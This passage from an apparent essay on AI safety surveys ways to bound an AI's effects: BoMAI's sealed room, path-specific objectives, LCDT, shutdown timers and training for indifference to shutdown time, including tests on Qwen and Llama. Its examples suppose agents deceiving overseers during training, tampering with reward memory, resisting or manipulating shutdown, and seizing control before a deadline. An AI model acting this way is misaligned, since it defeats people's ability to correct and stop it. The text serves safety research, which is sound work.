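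Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* relies more on the AI's surroundings to limit its effects. An AI may have large effects within a chosen domain as long as they cannot "diffuse" out of it, either because a boundary stops them or because nothing connects the domain to the rest of the world. The post discusses a scheme that would train a scientist AI only on texts in Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate only the passages about medical research into English, so the scientist AI would have to trick the translator before it could trick a person. Mateusz does not present this as a fully serious plan, but it shows how designers could restrict a causal path without changing the AI's goals.

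### A door that ends the episode

If designers tie a barrier to an AI's reward, the barrier can also change what the AI has reason to do. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a reinforcement learner, which is an agent that learns which actions bring it reward.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Their exchanges are divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's rewards. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode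 begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

In the workshop, an effect could leave the room and return in time to matter, but BoMAI's room prevents this. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it was trying to earn. Taking over a power station or a government would gain it nothing, however easy it was. They call such an agent "unambitious" and present it as an exception to the argument that an agent with almost any goal will seek power because power would help achieve it.

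BoMAI can still be useful inside its room. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while calling on the mentor less and less.

BoMAI's weakness is that it has to learn how its world works, and it could reach a wrong conclusion that fits all its experience. Its reward might be the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both explanations fit BoMAI's past rewards equally well. An agent that accepted the second explanation would have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that eventually overwrites the stored number.

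To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour explanations that need little memory during an episode. An explanation that uses ℓ memory cells gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, an extra 20 cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. Memory used between episodes does not affect this weight, so an explanation based on the operator's typing can leave the outside world fixed during the episode and update it afterwards. An explanation in which the reward depends on the outside effects of the current actions must compute those effects before it can predict the reward, which takes memory during the episode.

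The safety result depends on this difference in memory, which Cohen and colleagues have to assume. Their *space requirements assumption* concerns world-models, which are BoMAI's candidate explanations of how actions lead to rewards. Suppose a world-model is close to accurate and makes an episode's rewards depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. The assumption is that this world-model needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate one does. Given that assumption, they prove that BoMAI will eventually stop using such world-models for good, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

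There is little evidence for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of learning agents and found that, among those with above-median scores, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but not the claim about sealed rooms and reward. The theorem also puts no limit on how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

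Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope designers of practical systems can borrow its features. Even a working version would have one causal path to the outside world, through the operator, who leaves after reading BoMAI's text. That text could contain bad advice or a threat.

### Scoring actions as if a path were closed

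Most AI systems cannot work in a sealed room. A recommender system has to show people the articles it picks, and those articles may change what people like. Designers can leave a causal path like this physically open but calculate the AI's score as if it were closed.

Researchers specify the path with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with one kind of node for the agent's decisions, another for the quantities it tries to maximise, and a third for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) shows how to use such a graph to identify what an agent might have an incentive to observe or control. When the agent makes a single decision, it can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that decision, through that thing, to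 a quantity it tries to maximise.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this rule to protect parts of the world they call *delicate*. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence over it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may not be able to say which beliefs an AI should encourage, and may think it wrong to try. The price of an asset could be another, because deliberately influencing it may count as illegal market manipulation.

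An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected total reward,

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(a))],

where U is the total reward and Z(a) is how the delicate part of the world develops if the agent takes action a. A *path-specific objective* replaces the second a with a default action ā:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))].

The objective still counts the effects of the agent's action through other paths, but it uses the value the delicate part would have had under the default.

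Suppose a recommender will show a user ten articles this week and a hundred next month. The user currently clicks on 60 per cent of science articles and 40 per cent of articles designed to provoke outrage. Science articles leave these tastes unchanged, but ten outrage articles would raise the click rate for outrage to 90 per cent. The path-specific score uses the user's present tastes throughout:

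| Plan | Clicks this week | Clicks next month | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science both times | 6 | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Outrage both times | 4 | 90 | 94 | 44 |

The ordinary recommender accepts two fewer clicks this week in order to change the user's tastes, which brings 50 extra clicks later. The path-specific objective doesn't count those 50 clicks, so a recommender with that objective shows science articles. If good science articles also made the user visit more often, clicks from those visits would still count, because the designers excluded only effects that pass through the user's tastes.

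An agent of this kind neither tries to change the delicate part nor tries to preserve it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way, because its objective treats the person as still standing there, so pushing gains nothing. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, even if its own random error caused the fall.

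Designers have to choose the default action, which plays the same role as the baseline in an impact penalty. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a policy that people trust. Where that is too hard, designers can use a rule of thumb for how the delicate part normally develops, or assume that it stays as it is. Farquhar and colleagues also show that several earlier proposals are special cases of their method, including one that rewards an AI according to a frozen model of a person's preferences.

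### Treating other agents as out of reach

Designers could close every causal path that runs through another agent's choices, instead of listing delicate things one by one. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action whose effects an agent expects to be best. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a variant called "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). Before making a decision, an LCDT agent edits its causal diagram, cutting the last arrow on every path from that decision to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It then chooses as though its action could not influence those decisions, which it predicts from a fixed guess about its own behaviour.

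The aim is to remove the incentive to deceive. The post considers an agent that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use. In training, misbehaving earns 1 point and ends the game, while behaving well lets the agent continue. In use, nobody is checking, and misbehaving earns 4 points. An agent that plans ahead may behave well in training to earn the 4 points later. An LCDT agent assumes that its behavior in training does not affect the overseer, so it considers only the possibility that it is already in use. It therefore misbehaves every time, including in training, where designers can see the problem.

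This makes the agent much less useful. It cannot ask someone to open a door, because it assumes asking will not affect what the person does. The post therefore proposes LCDT mainly for systems that imitate or simulate people, which need to predict human decisions but not influence them.

LCDT also leaves some harmful paths open. An agent could start building a paperclip factory today if it predicts that it will keep building tomorrow regardless of what it does today, since the plan does not depend on influencing anyone. It could also change the effect of a person's choice without influencing the choice itself. For example, if someone is about to press one of two buttons, the agent could swap the wires behind the buttons.

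### Closing paths during training

Some recent proposals close causal paths in the training process. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains an agent on each action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of where the action is likely to lead, but not on rewards from later actions. The paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that this agent has an incentive to control its present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control those later states and rewards too. The path through the overseer stays open, so the agent can still gain by making a bad action look promising.

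Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to keep all the consequences of a system's answers out of its training. Their Predictor learns from a fixed set of data to estimate how likely statements are to be true. They call the training *consequence-invariant* because what happens after someone uses a prediction never affects it. Such a system might forecast that its own answer will cause a run on a bank, but training would never have rewarded it for giving a false answer to prevent one.

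Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause harm even when a safety check can block its answers. To get past the check, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors do this, and that training that never rewards consequences does not directly favor them. The proof assumes, among other things, that such Predictors are rare enough in a real system.

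The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and people could still build the Predictor into an agent that pursues its own goals. What readers do with the answers can also affect the world in any way.

### Exempting one path from the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein approach paths from the opposite direction. Their impact penalty, the R in U = u − μR, discourages large effects by any route, which may stop the AI from doing anything useful. They therefore exempt one path that the designers want the AI to use, such as a message O that it sends to them. The penalty becomes

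R = max over V of |P(V|X, O) − P(V|¬X, O)|.

As before, X means that the AI is on, ¬X means that it is off, and V is a set of values for the chosen variables. Both sides of the comparison now include the same message. This only makes sense if the message is possible when the AI is off, so a backup device sends random text in that case.

Suppose the AI sends the apprentice instructions for repairing the well. The apprentice would be just as likely to repair it if identical instructions had appeared by chance, so the repair adds nothing to R. If the AI also copies itself onto a neighbour's computer, nothing in the comparison world matches the copy, and R rises sharply. The exemption therefore confines the risk to one channel, the message, which Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge can still be very dangerous.

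The comparison world is also bizarre, because a backup device that picks 100 characters at random from a set of 30 would produce any particular message only about once in 10¹⁴⁸ attempts. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having a chatbot or a person write the message when the AI is off, so that a coherent text is no longer surprising. But unless the impact measure exempts the message's content, the AI would then minimize its impact by imitating the chatbot perfectly.

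They avoid this problem by exempting a sign of success from the penalty, instead of the message's content. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen share beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good, and the penalty compares only worlds in which they make that announcement. The random device would pick the best share one time in a thousand, so the comparison world is lucky but not strange. The AI can then make it likely that its owners get a result they could have reached by luck. The announcement must not become the AI's goal, because the AI could find easier ways to get it than giving good advice.

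The two AIs that each supply half of a laser's aim can deflect the asteroid only through a causal path that exists when both are on. Each AI's penalty is calculated as if the other AI were off, so neither penalty counts the deflection. Either AI would still receive a large penalty for escaping from its box, because an escape has a large impact even if the other AI is off. The penalties would also not count any harm that required both outputs, although neither AI would have a reason to aim for it.

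Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to extend this to robots that move around and may meet. Each robot would have to explain away the sight of the other, and they expect its behaviour to become undefined. An AI might avoid this by learning a general concept of low impact from worlds in which the other AI is off, then applying that concept everywhere. But the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits every world the AI would have learned from. They found no easy way to rule out such concepts.

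### Effects that follow a closed path anyway

An AI can still cause effects through a path it has no incentive to use, unless a physical barrier blocks that path. Suppose the agent in the ice cream example has to run along a narrow quay, and will knock the person into the river unless it slows down. The fall doesn't help the agent, so it isn't using the person as a means. But its score is calculated as if the person were still standing on the quay, so it has no reason to slow down. An impact penalty that included the person's position would count the fall.

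For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences that pull in many directions. Proving that something is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which can be done by observing harm.

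Their own experiment simulated an unstable case, in which recommenders showed ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. The researchers then based the replacements on a path-specific score that ignored changes in users' tastes.

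The users' tastes changed more slowly, and the recommenders lost no meaningful accuracy. But the tastes still drifted somewhat even when a program chose articles at random, and they drifted faster when the choices were accurate, because an accurate recommender shows the same topics more often. Much of the harm in this simulation therefore came from recommending articles accurately. Farquhar and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which the articles that interest a user most also happen to radicalise that user, so a recommender would choose them even if it had no incentive to change anyone's beliefs.

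### How the diagram sets the limit

A path-specific objective blocks only the causal paths that its designers have drawn in the causal diagram. Suppose the recommender's designers mark the user's tastes as delicate but leave out the user's mood. If anxious people click more, the recommender can earn clicks by making the user anxious, and those clicks will count fully toward its score. If the designers had included mood in the delicate state, the same data would have produced a different recommender.

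BoMAI's memory problem is similar. In the designers' diagram, the operator determines the reward, and no path leads from BoMAI's actions through the outside world back to the reward. But there is such a path if the reward is really whatever the memory holds. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a diagram do not guarantee that the agent will behave "nicely". Its behavior depends on the model that the agent itself uses, so they needed the memory penalty and the assumption behind it.

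LCDT depends on the diagram even more heavily, because the diagram must show which nodes are agents. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* warns that LCDT loses all its guarantees without this information. An AI might model a person as a collection of interacting parts, none of which is an agent by itself. It would then cut no arrows and could deceive the person like any other planner. The post expresses hope that AI systems trained on human language will naturally learn the concept of an agent.

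Even with the right diagram, designers generally cannot measure by experiment a path-specific effect that unfolds over more than one step. For the recommender, they would need a user whose visits reflected having seen the outrage articles but whose tastes reflected not having seen them, and no such user exists. They can instead calculate the effect in a simulation or estimate it under further assumptions. A poor estimate still removes the incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, though it may lead the agent to choose less useful actions.

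Someone also has to decide which paths are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues let their recommenders build users' loyalty but not shape their tastes, because they considered it fine to win people's loyalty by serving them well. But the designer of a gambling app might reasonably treat loyalty as delicate too.

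## Setting a deadline after which nothing counts

A deadline, also called a horizon, is a time after which nothing that happens changes the agent's score. Designers only have to choose the time, whereas an impact penalty needs a list of variables and a path-specific objective needs a diagram of causes. Both the list and the diagram depend on what people think matters. People who disagree about whether a gambling app may cultivate loyalty can still agree on when it is 1pm. Time is also a single quantity, so an agent can't trade one kind of overrun for another, as happened in the chemical plant example when a little poison replaced harmless oxygen.

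A deadline also removes much of the reason to seek power. Suppose an agent earns one point a second and expects to run for a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. A one-in-a-million risk of being switched off at the start lowers its expected score by about 30 billion points. It would gain by spending a whole year removing that risk, since it would give up only about 32 million points. If it stops earning points after ten minutes, the same risk lowers its expected score by at most 0.0006 points, less than it earns in a thousandth of a second. Power that it could use only after the deadline would not raise its score. BoMAI has no use for the outside world for the same reason, although in its case a door enforces the deadline.

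A deadline in an agent's objective limits which outcomes the agent cares about, while the time limits developers already use restrict when it can act. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. It suggests recording the limit in a field named "latest_time", next to the maximum cost and the permitted tools. In one example, the assistant offers to book a business trip within 24 hours. An assistant that cared about next year could obey this timer and still spend the 24 hours trying to influence next year. A deadline in the objective would remove that motive, but would not by itself switch the machine off.

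### Scoring rules with an end date

Reinforcement learners usually add up rewards for ever, with later rewards counting for less:

U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value. The weight keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so a large enough reward in the distant future can still outweigh all the nearer ones.

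Theorists shrink a reward's weight by the same factor at every step because, under other delay-based rules, an agent's preferences can reverse merely as time passes. For example, it might prefer eleven buckets in 101 days to ten in 100 days, but 100 days later prefer ten that day to eleven the next. Others could profit by charging it to swap one option for the other now and to swap back later.

David Dalrymple (davidad) showed in 2022 that a sudden drop in weight at 1pm doesn't cause the same trouble if the agent has a clock. The weight then depends on when the reward arrives, not on how long the agent must wait for it. A reward at 1:05pm is worthless whether the agent considers it at noon or at 12:59, so the agent never changes its mind.

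His *time-bounded utility function* is a pair (τ, R). The number τ is how many steps count, and Rₜ(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t. The total is

U = Σ Rₜ(sₜ, aₜ), for t from 0 to τ − 1.

Designers can join two of these functions in sequence. The agent follows the first for τ₁ steps and then the second, whose clock starts again from zero:

- at each step t below τ₁, the reward is R₁(t);
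- at each step from τ₁ to τ₁ + τ₂ − 1, the reward is R₂(t − τ₁).

If the broomstick has 600 steps to fill the cauldron and 300 to sweep the floor, the joined function covers 900 steps, and the deadline is the end of the last task. The broomstick counts the sweeping from the first step, so it has a reason to fill the cauldron in a way that makes sweeping easy. Designers who want it to ignore the next task have to score the two tasks separately, as Cohen and colleagues do with BoMAI's episodes.

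### A timer that makes shutdown the best move

Dalrymple uses this joining to build a shutdown timer. The first part is the task, which lasts τ₁ steps and has rewards between R_min and R_max. The second part can be a single step. The agent gets 0 in that step if it has shut down, and otherwise

−C × τ₁ × (R_max − R_min),

where C is a number above 1 that the designers choose. The quantity τ₁ × (R_max − R_min) is the most that good work could ever add to the task score, so failing to shut down costs C times as much as the whole task is worth.

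Suppose the task has 600 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and C = 100. The penalty is then 100 × 600 × 1 = 60,000 points. The proof that an optimal agent shuts down with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C, here 99 per cent, compares two policies:

1. Take any policy that shuts down with a probability p below 99 per cent. It can earn at most 600 points on the task, and it expects to lose (1 − p) × 60,000 points, which is more than 600. Its expected total is below zero.
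2. Take a policy that is certain to shut down. However badly it does the task, it earns at least 0 and pays no penalty.
3. The certain policy scores higher, so the first policy cannot be optimal.

A policy with a 98 per cent chance of shutting down, for instance, has an expected score of at most 600 − 1,200 = −600 points. The general proof follows the same steps. If p is below 1 − 1/C, the expected penalty is more than τ₁(R_max − R_min), so the policy's expected score is less than τ₁R_min. A policy that is certain to shut down earns at least τ₁R_min.

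The 99 per cent figure is a worst case. An agent would run a 1 per cent risk of staying on only if doing so gained it all 600 points. To gain a single point, it would accept an extra risk of at most 1 in 60,000. Designers can raise the bound to 99.9 per cent by setting C = 1,000.

The second step assumes that some policy shuts down with certainty. Real hardware can't guarantee this, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. If the most reliable policy shuts down with probability q, the same argument gives a lower bound of q − 1/C. With q = 99.9 per cent and C = 100, the agent shuts down with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent. Raising its chance of shutting down from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would also gain the agent 0.0009 × 60,000 = 54 points. A larger C increases this gain, perhaps enough for the agent to build a second machine to check the first.

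A timer is easier to build than a shutdown button. Researchers have struggled to design an agent that neither prevents people from pressing its button nor tempts them to press it. A timer runs out whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to manipulate. The agent also has no reason to slow its own clock, because under its current scoring it would lose 60,000 points for a late shutdown. But the agent still does not accept correction. If someone tries to switch it off in the third minute, it may resist because it would lose seven minutes of reward.

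Training such an agent requires only a small change to standard methods. The agent receives the current step as an input and learns the value of each action at each step, written Q(t, s, a). Since nothing counts after the last step, every value there is zero, and the learner can work backwards:

Q(t, s, a) = Rₜ(s, a) + the expected value of the best action at step t + 1.

The proof covers an agent that solves this equation exactly. Practical training only approximates the solution, and the resulting agent may have learned some other goal.

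### When seizing control still pays

A deadline makes power useless after a certain time, but the agent may still want power before then. Dalrymple's example is a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry. If taking over the world needs at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But if it could make itself safe from interruption in two minutes, it might do that first, since it would still have eight minutes to fold.

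Let p be the chance that someone switches the robot off early if it does nothing about it, and suppose for simplicity that this would cost it all ten minutes of work. It can then expect 10 × (1 − p) minutes of folding. Securing itself pays if

8 > 10 × (1 − p), or p > 20 per cent.

If an early shutdown would on average cost only half the work, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

The first threshold is the time needed to seize control divided by the time allowed. With ten hours instead of ten minutes, the same two-minute measure is worthwhile once the risk of interruption exceeds about 0.3 per cent. With a deadline a year away, even spending a day taking over the world is worthwhile once that risk exceeds about 0.3 per cent. The threshold is also lower for more capable agents, because they need less time to seize control. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman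 and colleagues (2024) consider Dalrymple's timer helpful but doubt that designers can always find a duration long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

Designers could divide a long project into short tasks, with shorter tasks for more dangerous agents, and let people inspect the results before each restart. This protects people only if no task's score includes rewards from later tasks. People also have to choose the tasks and write any long-term requirements into their goals. A robot given ten minutes to lay bricks has no incentive to build a wall that will stand next year unless its ten-minute goal includes that.

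### Letting the agent choose when to finish

A fixed deadline has to be set before anyone knows how long the task will take. If the deadline is too early, the agent fails. If it is too late, the agent spends the remaining hours on ever smaller improvements. One alternative lets the agent choose its own finishing time T by maximising

U(T) − λT,

where U(T) is a score, with a fixed minimum and maximum, for the state of the world at time T, and λ is the price of each second.

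The formula still implies a latest possible finish. By stopping at once, the agent gets at least U_min. If it runs until T, it gets at most U_max − λT. It therefore never chooses a T above

T_max = (U_max − U_min) / λ.

The broomstick's score lies between 0 and 1, so a price of 0.001 per second gives a limit of 1,000 seconds. It normally stops much earlier, as soon as another second would cost more than it gained. Suppose it can carry water for 300 seconds, add an extra bucket, or keep checking the level for ten minutes:

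| Finishing time | Chance the cauldron is full | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 0.95 | 0.650 | 0.920 |
| 360 seconds | 0.99 | 0.630 | 0.954 |
| 600 seconds | 0.999 | 0.399 | 0.939 |

The broomstick stops after 300 seconds at the higher value of λ and adds the extra bucket at the lower one. It doesn't spend ten minutes checking at either value, which is close to what Soares means by a system that does not try too hard. But λ needs tuning, as μ did. At 0.01 per second, the penalty for 300 seconds of work would be 3 points and the gain less than 1, so the broomstick would never start.

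The penalty works better if T means physical time instead of computing steps. An agent penalised for its own computing steps could delegate the work to another computer, but this wouldn't stop physical time from passing. The agent also needs a reason to be off at time T. Otherwise, designers may be left with a powerful optimiser that has no goal, or one that keeps working because it isn't sure that T has passed.

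### "By noon" and "as soon as possible"

A time penalty changes the agent's goal by giving it a reason to finish sooner. Suppose the broomstick could also divert the stream through the workshop, which fills the cauldron in 60 seconds and floods the floor. Both plans have a 95 per cent chance of success. If the goal is a full cauldron by 1pm, both score 0.95 and the broomstick has no reason to prefer the flood. With a penalty of λ = 0.001 per second, carrying buckets scores 0.65 and flooding scores 0.89, so the broomstick prefers the flood.

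An agent can fully meet the goal of finishing "by noon". Once its plan is reliable enough, finishing at ten is no better than finishing at 11:59. "As soon as possible" is open-ended, because finishing one second earlier is always an improvement, just as one more paperclip is for an agent that maximizes paperclips. Suppose an agent has to produce a new machine part, and the ordinary supplier needs three weeks. If the deadline is next month, the agent can place the order and wait. If it wants the part as soon as possible, it gains by threatening the supplier's staff into working through the night.

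The time penalty limits how much the broomstick can gain by hurrying. If its careful plan takes 300 seconds, finishing instantly would gain it only 0.3 points. But an agent that maximises its score takes a small gain as readily as a large one if nothing else in the score counts against it. Designers could apply the penalty only after noon, which would remove the incentive to hurry before then, but they would again have to choose a time in advance.

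### Whose clock sets the deadline

U(T) scores "the world at time T", but relativity makes that phrase ambiguous. Observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. The size of the disagreement is roughly vd/c², where v is their relative speed, d is the distance to the events and c is the speed of light. This is about a millionth of a second for a satellite moving at 8 kilometres a second and events 10,000 kilometres away, and about four days for someone walking along a street and events in the Andromeda galaxy.

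A designer can settle when the deadline falls by choosing a *reference frame*, a standard for assigning times to distant events. The obvious choice is the frame in which the AI is at rest when it starts. Leaving gravity aside, a clock that travels between two events never records more time than one that stays still between them, so the AI could not gain thinking time by moving. With gravity, clocks run slightly faster further from the Earth, so an AI that moved far out into space would gain about 0.02 seconds a year over a clock on the ground. A cautious designer could end the count as soon as either the reference clock or the AI's own clock reaches T.

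Another suggestion is to replace T with a region of space and time around the starting point and to penalize the agent for the region's size. If the agent chose the region, it might pick an odd shape that left out whatever looked bad. Penalizing the area of the boundary instead of the volume would discourage this. Few designers are likely to need these repairs, which matter when an objective scores the whole universe at one instant. For a task like filling a cauldron, an ordinary clock is enough to define the deadline.

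### Having no preference about when to stop

An agent with a deadline still wants to run until the deadline. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proposes to remove that wish without setting any date. He calls an agent's whole course of states and actions, up to its shutdown, a *trajectory*. The agent should have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, which means two things:

- it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end after the same number of steps;
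- it has no preference between any two trajectories that end after different numbers of steps.

Thornley defines "preference" by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose the broomstick can run for five or ten minutes. It always chooses four buckets over three when both runs last five minutes, and eight over seven when both last ten. It chooses at random between three buckets in five minutes and eight in ten, and would still do so if the eight became eighty. No ordinary scoring rule can describe this, because three buckets in five minutes would need the same score as both eight and eighty in ten. Eight and eighty would then have equal scores, yet the broomstick always chooses eighty over eight.

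Thornley accepts this oddity because several theorems indicate that agents will often have an incentive either to prevent or to cause their own shutdown. All of these theorems assume that the agent can rank every pair of options, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thornley's agent cannot, so the theorems don't apply to it.

One might fear that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that real choices never fix the length of a run. They only change the chances of each length, and he argues that a competent agent with these preferences will never pay to shift those chances. A person who is happy to let a coin decide has no reason to bribe whoever tosses it. Suppose the apprentice may stop the broomstick after five minutes, and that hiding his axe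 would cost the broomstick one bucket:

| | Leave the axe | Hide the axe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a five-minute run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Buckets in a five-minute run | 4 | 3 |
| Buckets in a ten-minute run | 8 | 7 |
| Expected buckets | 4.4 | 6.6 |

An ordinary agent hides the axe because hiding it has an expected value of 6.6 and leaving it has an expected value of 4.4. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. It leaves the axe because that is better in both a five-minute run and a ten-minute run. More generally, under some further conditions, it adds up the values for each possible length and ignores their probabilities, which here gives 12 for leaving the axe and 10 for hiding it. It behaves as though it could not affect when it will be shut down.

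People can stop Thornley's agent at any moment, whereas an agent with a deadline has a reason to resist shutdown until the deadline passes. But Thornley's agent has no date after which nothing counts. If it might run for a century, it cares about what happens throughout that century, and it can have good reasons to gather resources early. The argument also works only if resisting shutdown would hinder the agent's goals. If the most convenient place for its factory is on top of the off-switch, for example, it will build there.

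### Training agents to choose between lengths at random

To produce such preferences, Thornley and colleagues put an agent through a series of runs in the same gridworld and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. The reward for a coin worth c is

0.9^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is how many lengths are available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in both of its first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent that remembered its earlier runs would alternate. The researchers don't give the agent that memory, so the agent's best policy is to choose each length half the time and to collect as much as possible in runs of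 either length.

In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, each for 131,072 runs, and measured two things. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the randomness of its choice of length, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split:

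neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length).

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and scored 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness. The others pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness.

The method needs only a rough value for m. In another gridworld, the researchers left m out and varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the first coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the second. At a neutrality of 0.5, an agent chooses the less common length about one time in nine.

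These agents were trained and tested in the same gridworld. Cullen and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, none of them a rotation or reflection of a training gridworld. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and about 0.74 for usefulness. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than ordinary agents in the new gridworlds, although the ordinary agents did better in the training gridworlds. The researchers suspect that random choices kept their agents from memorising the training set.

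The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5 to 48.7 per cent, and Llama's from 78.9 to 50.2 per cent. Both models still almost always avoided the bad options.

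A harder test resembled the choice about the axe. In 500 further prompts, the models could pay to make a longer run more likely. Paying raised the expected score but lowered the score for every possible length. Training had never included choices of this kind:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
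| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The models moved in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts, but under the theory they should never accept a lower score to influence the shutdown time, and a model that samples its answers would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases. Llama also generalised too broadly, because it remained reluctant to influence the shutdown time in a control test where doing so improved the score for every run length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, where the prompts described influencing a human overseer, training reduced how often the model accepted a lower score to do so from 91 to 47 per cent. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions about imaginary runs, so they show which answers the models select when the effects on the score are stated, but not what an agent would do about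 its own shutdown.

### What indifference to length costs

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers a thousand. An agent that chooses between them at random collects about 500 on average, while an ordinary agent collects a thousand. Both score 1 for usefulness, because each collects everything available in the run it has chosen. If there were ten possible lengths and only one were worth much, the random agent would collect about a tenth as much as the ordinary agent.

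Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would match the ordinary meaning of "useful" better. They reject that measure because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on it, and might therefore resist shutdown. Thornley also argues that agents in the real world will rarely face a plain choice between lengths, so they will not choose at random in important tasks. But an agent could still be less useful if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, because an agent that never gives anything up to change its chances of shutdown would not stop work to recharge. Designers would have to define shutdown so that it excludes flat batteries but includes every way in which people might want to stop the agent.

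Whether this training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks existing arguments don't show that competent agents would resist if people asked them to stop in order to prevent a catastrophe. The request itself would be evidence that continuing would be harmful. That would give an agent a reason to comply if it gave any weight to human welfare, but Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that give it none.

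## Leaving the boundary to human judgement

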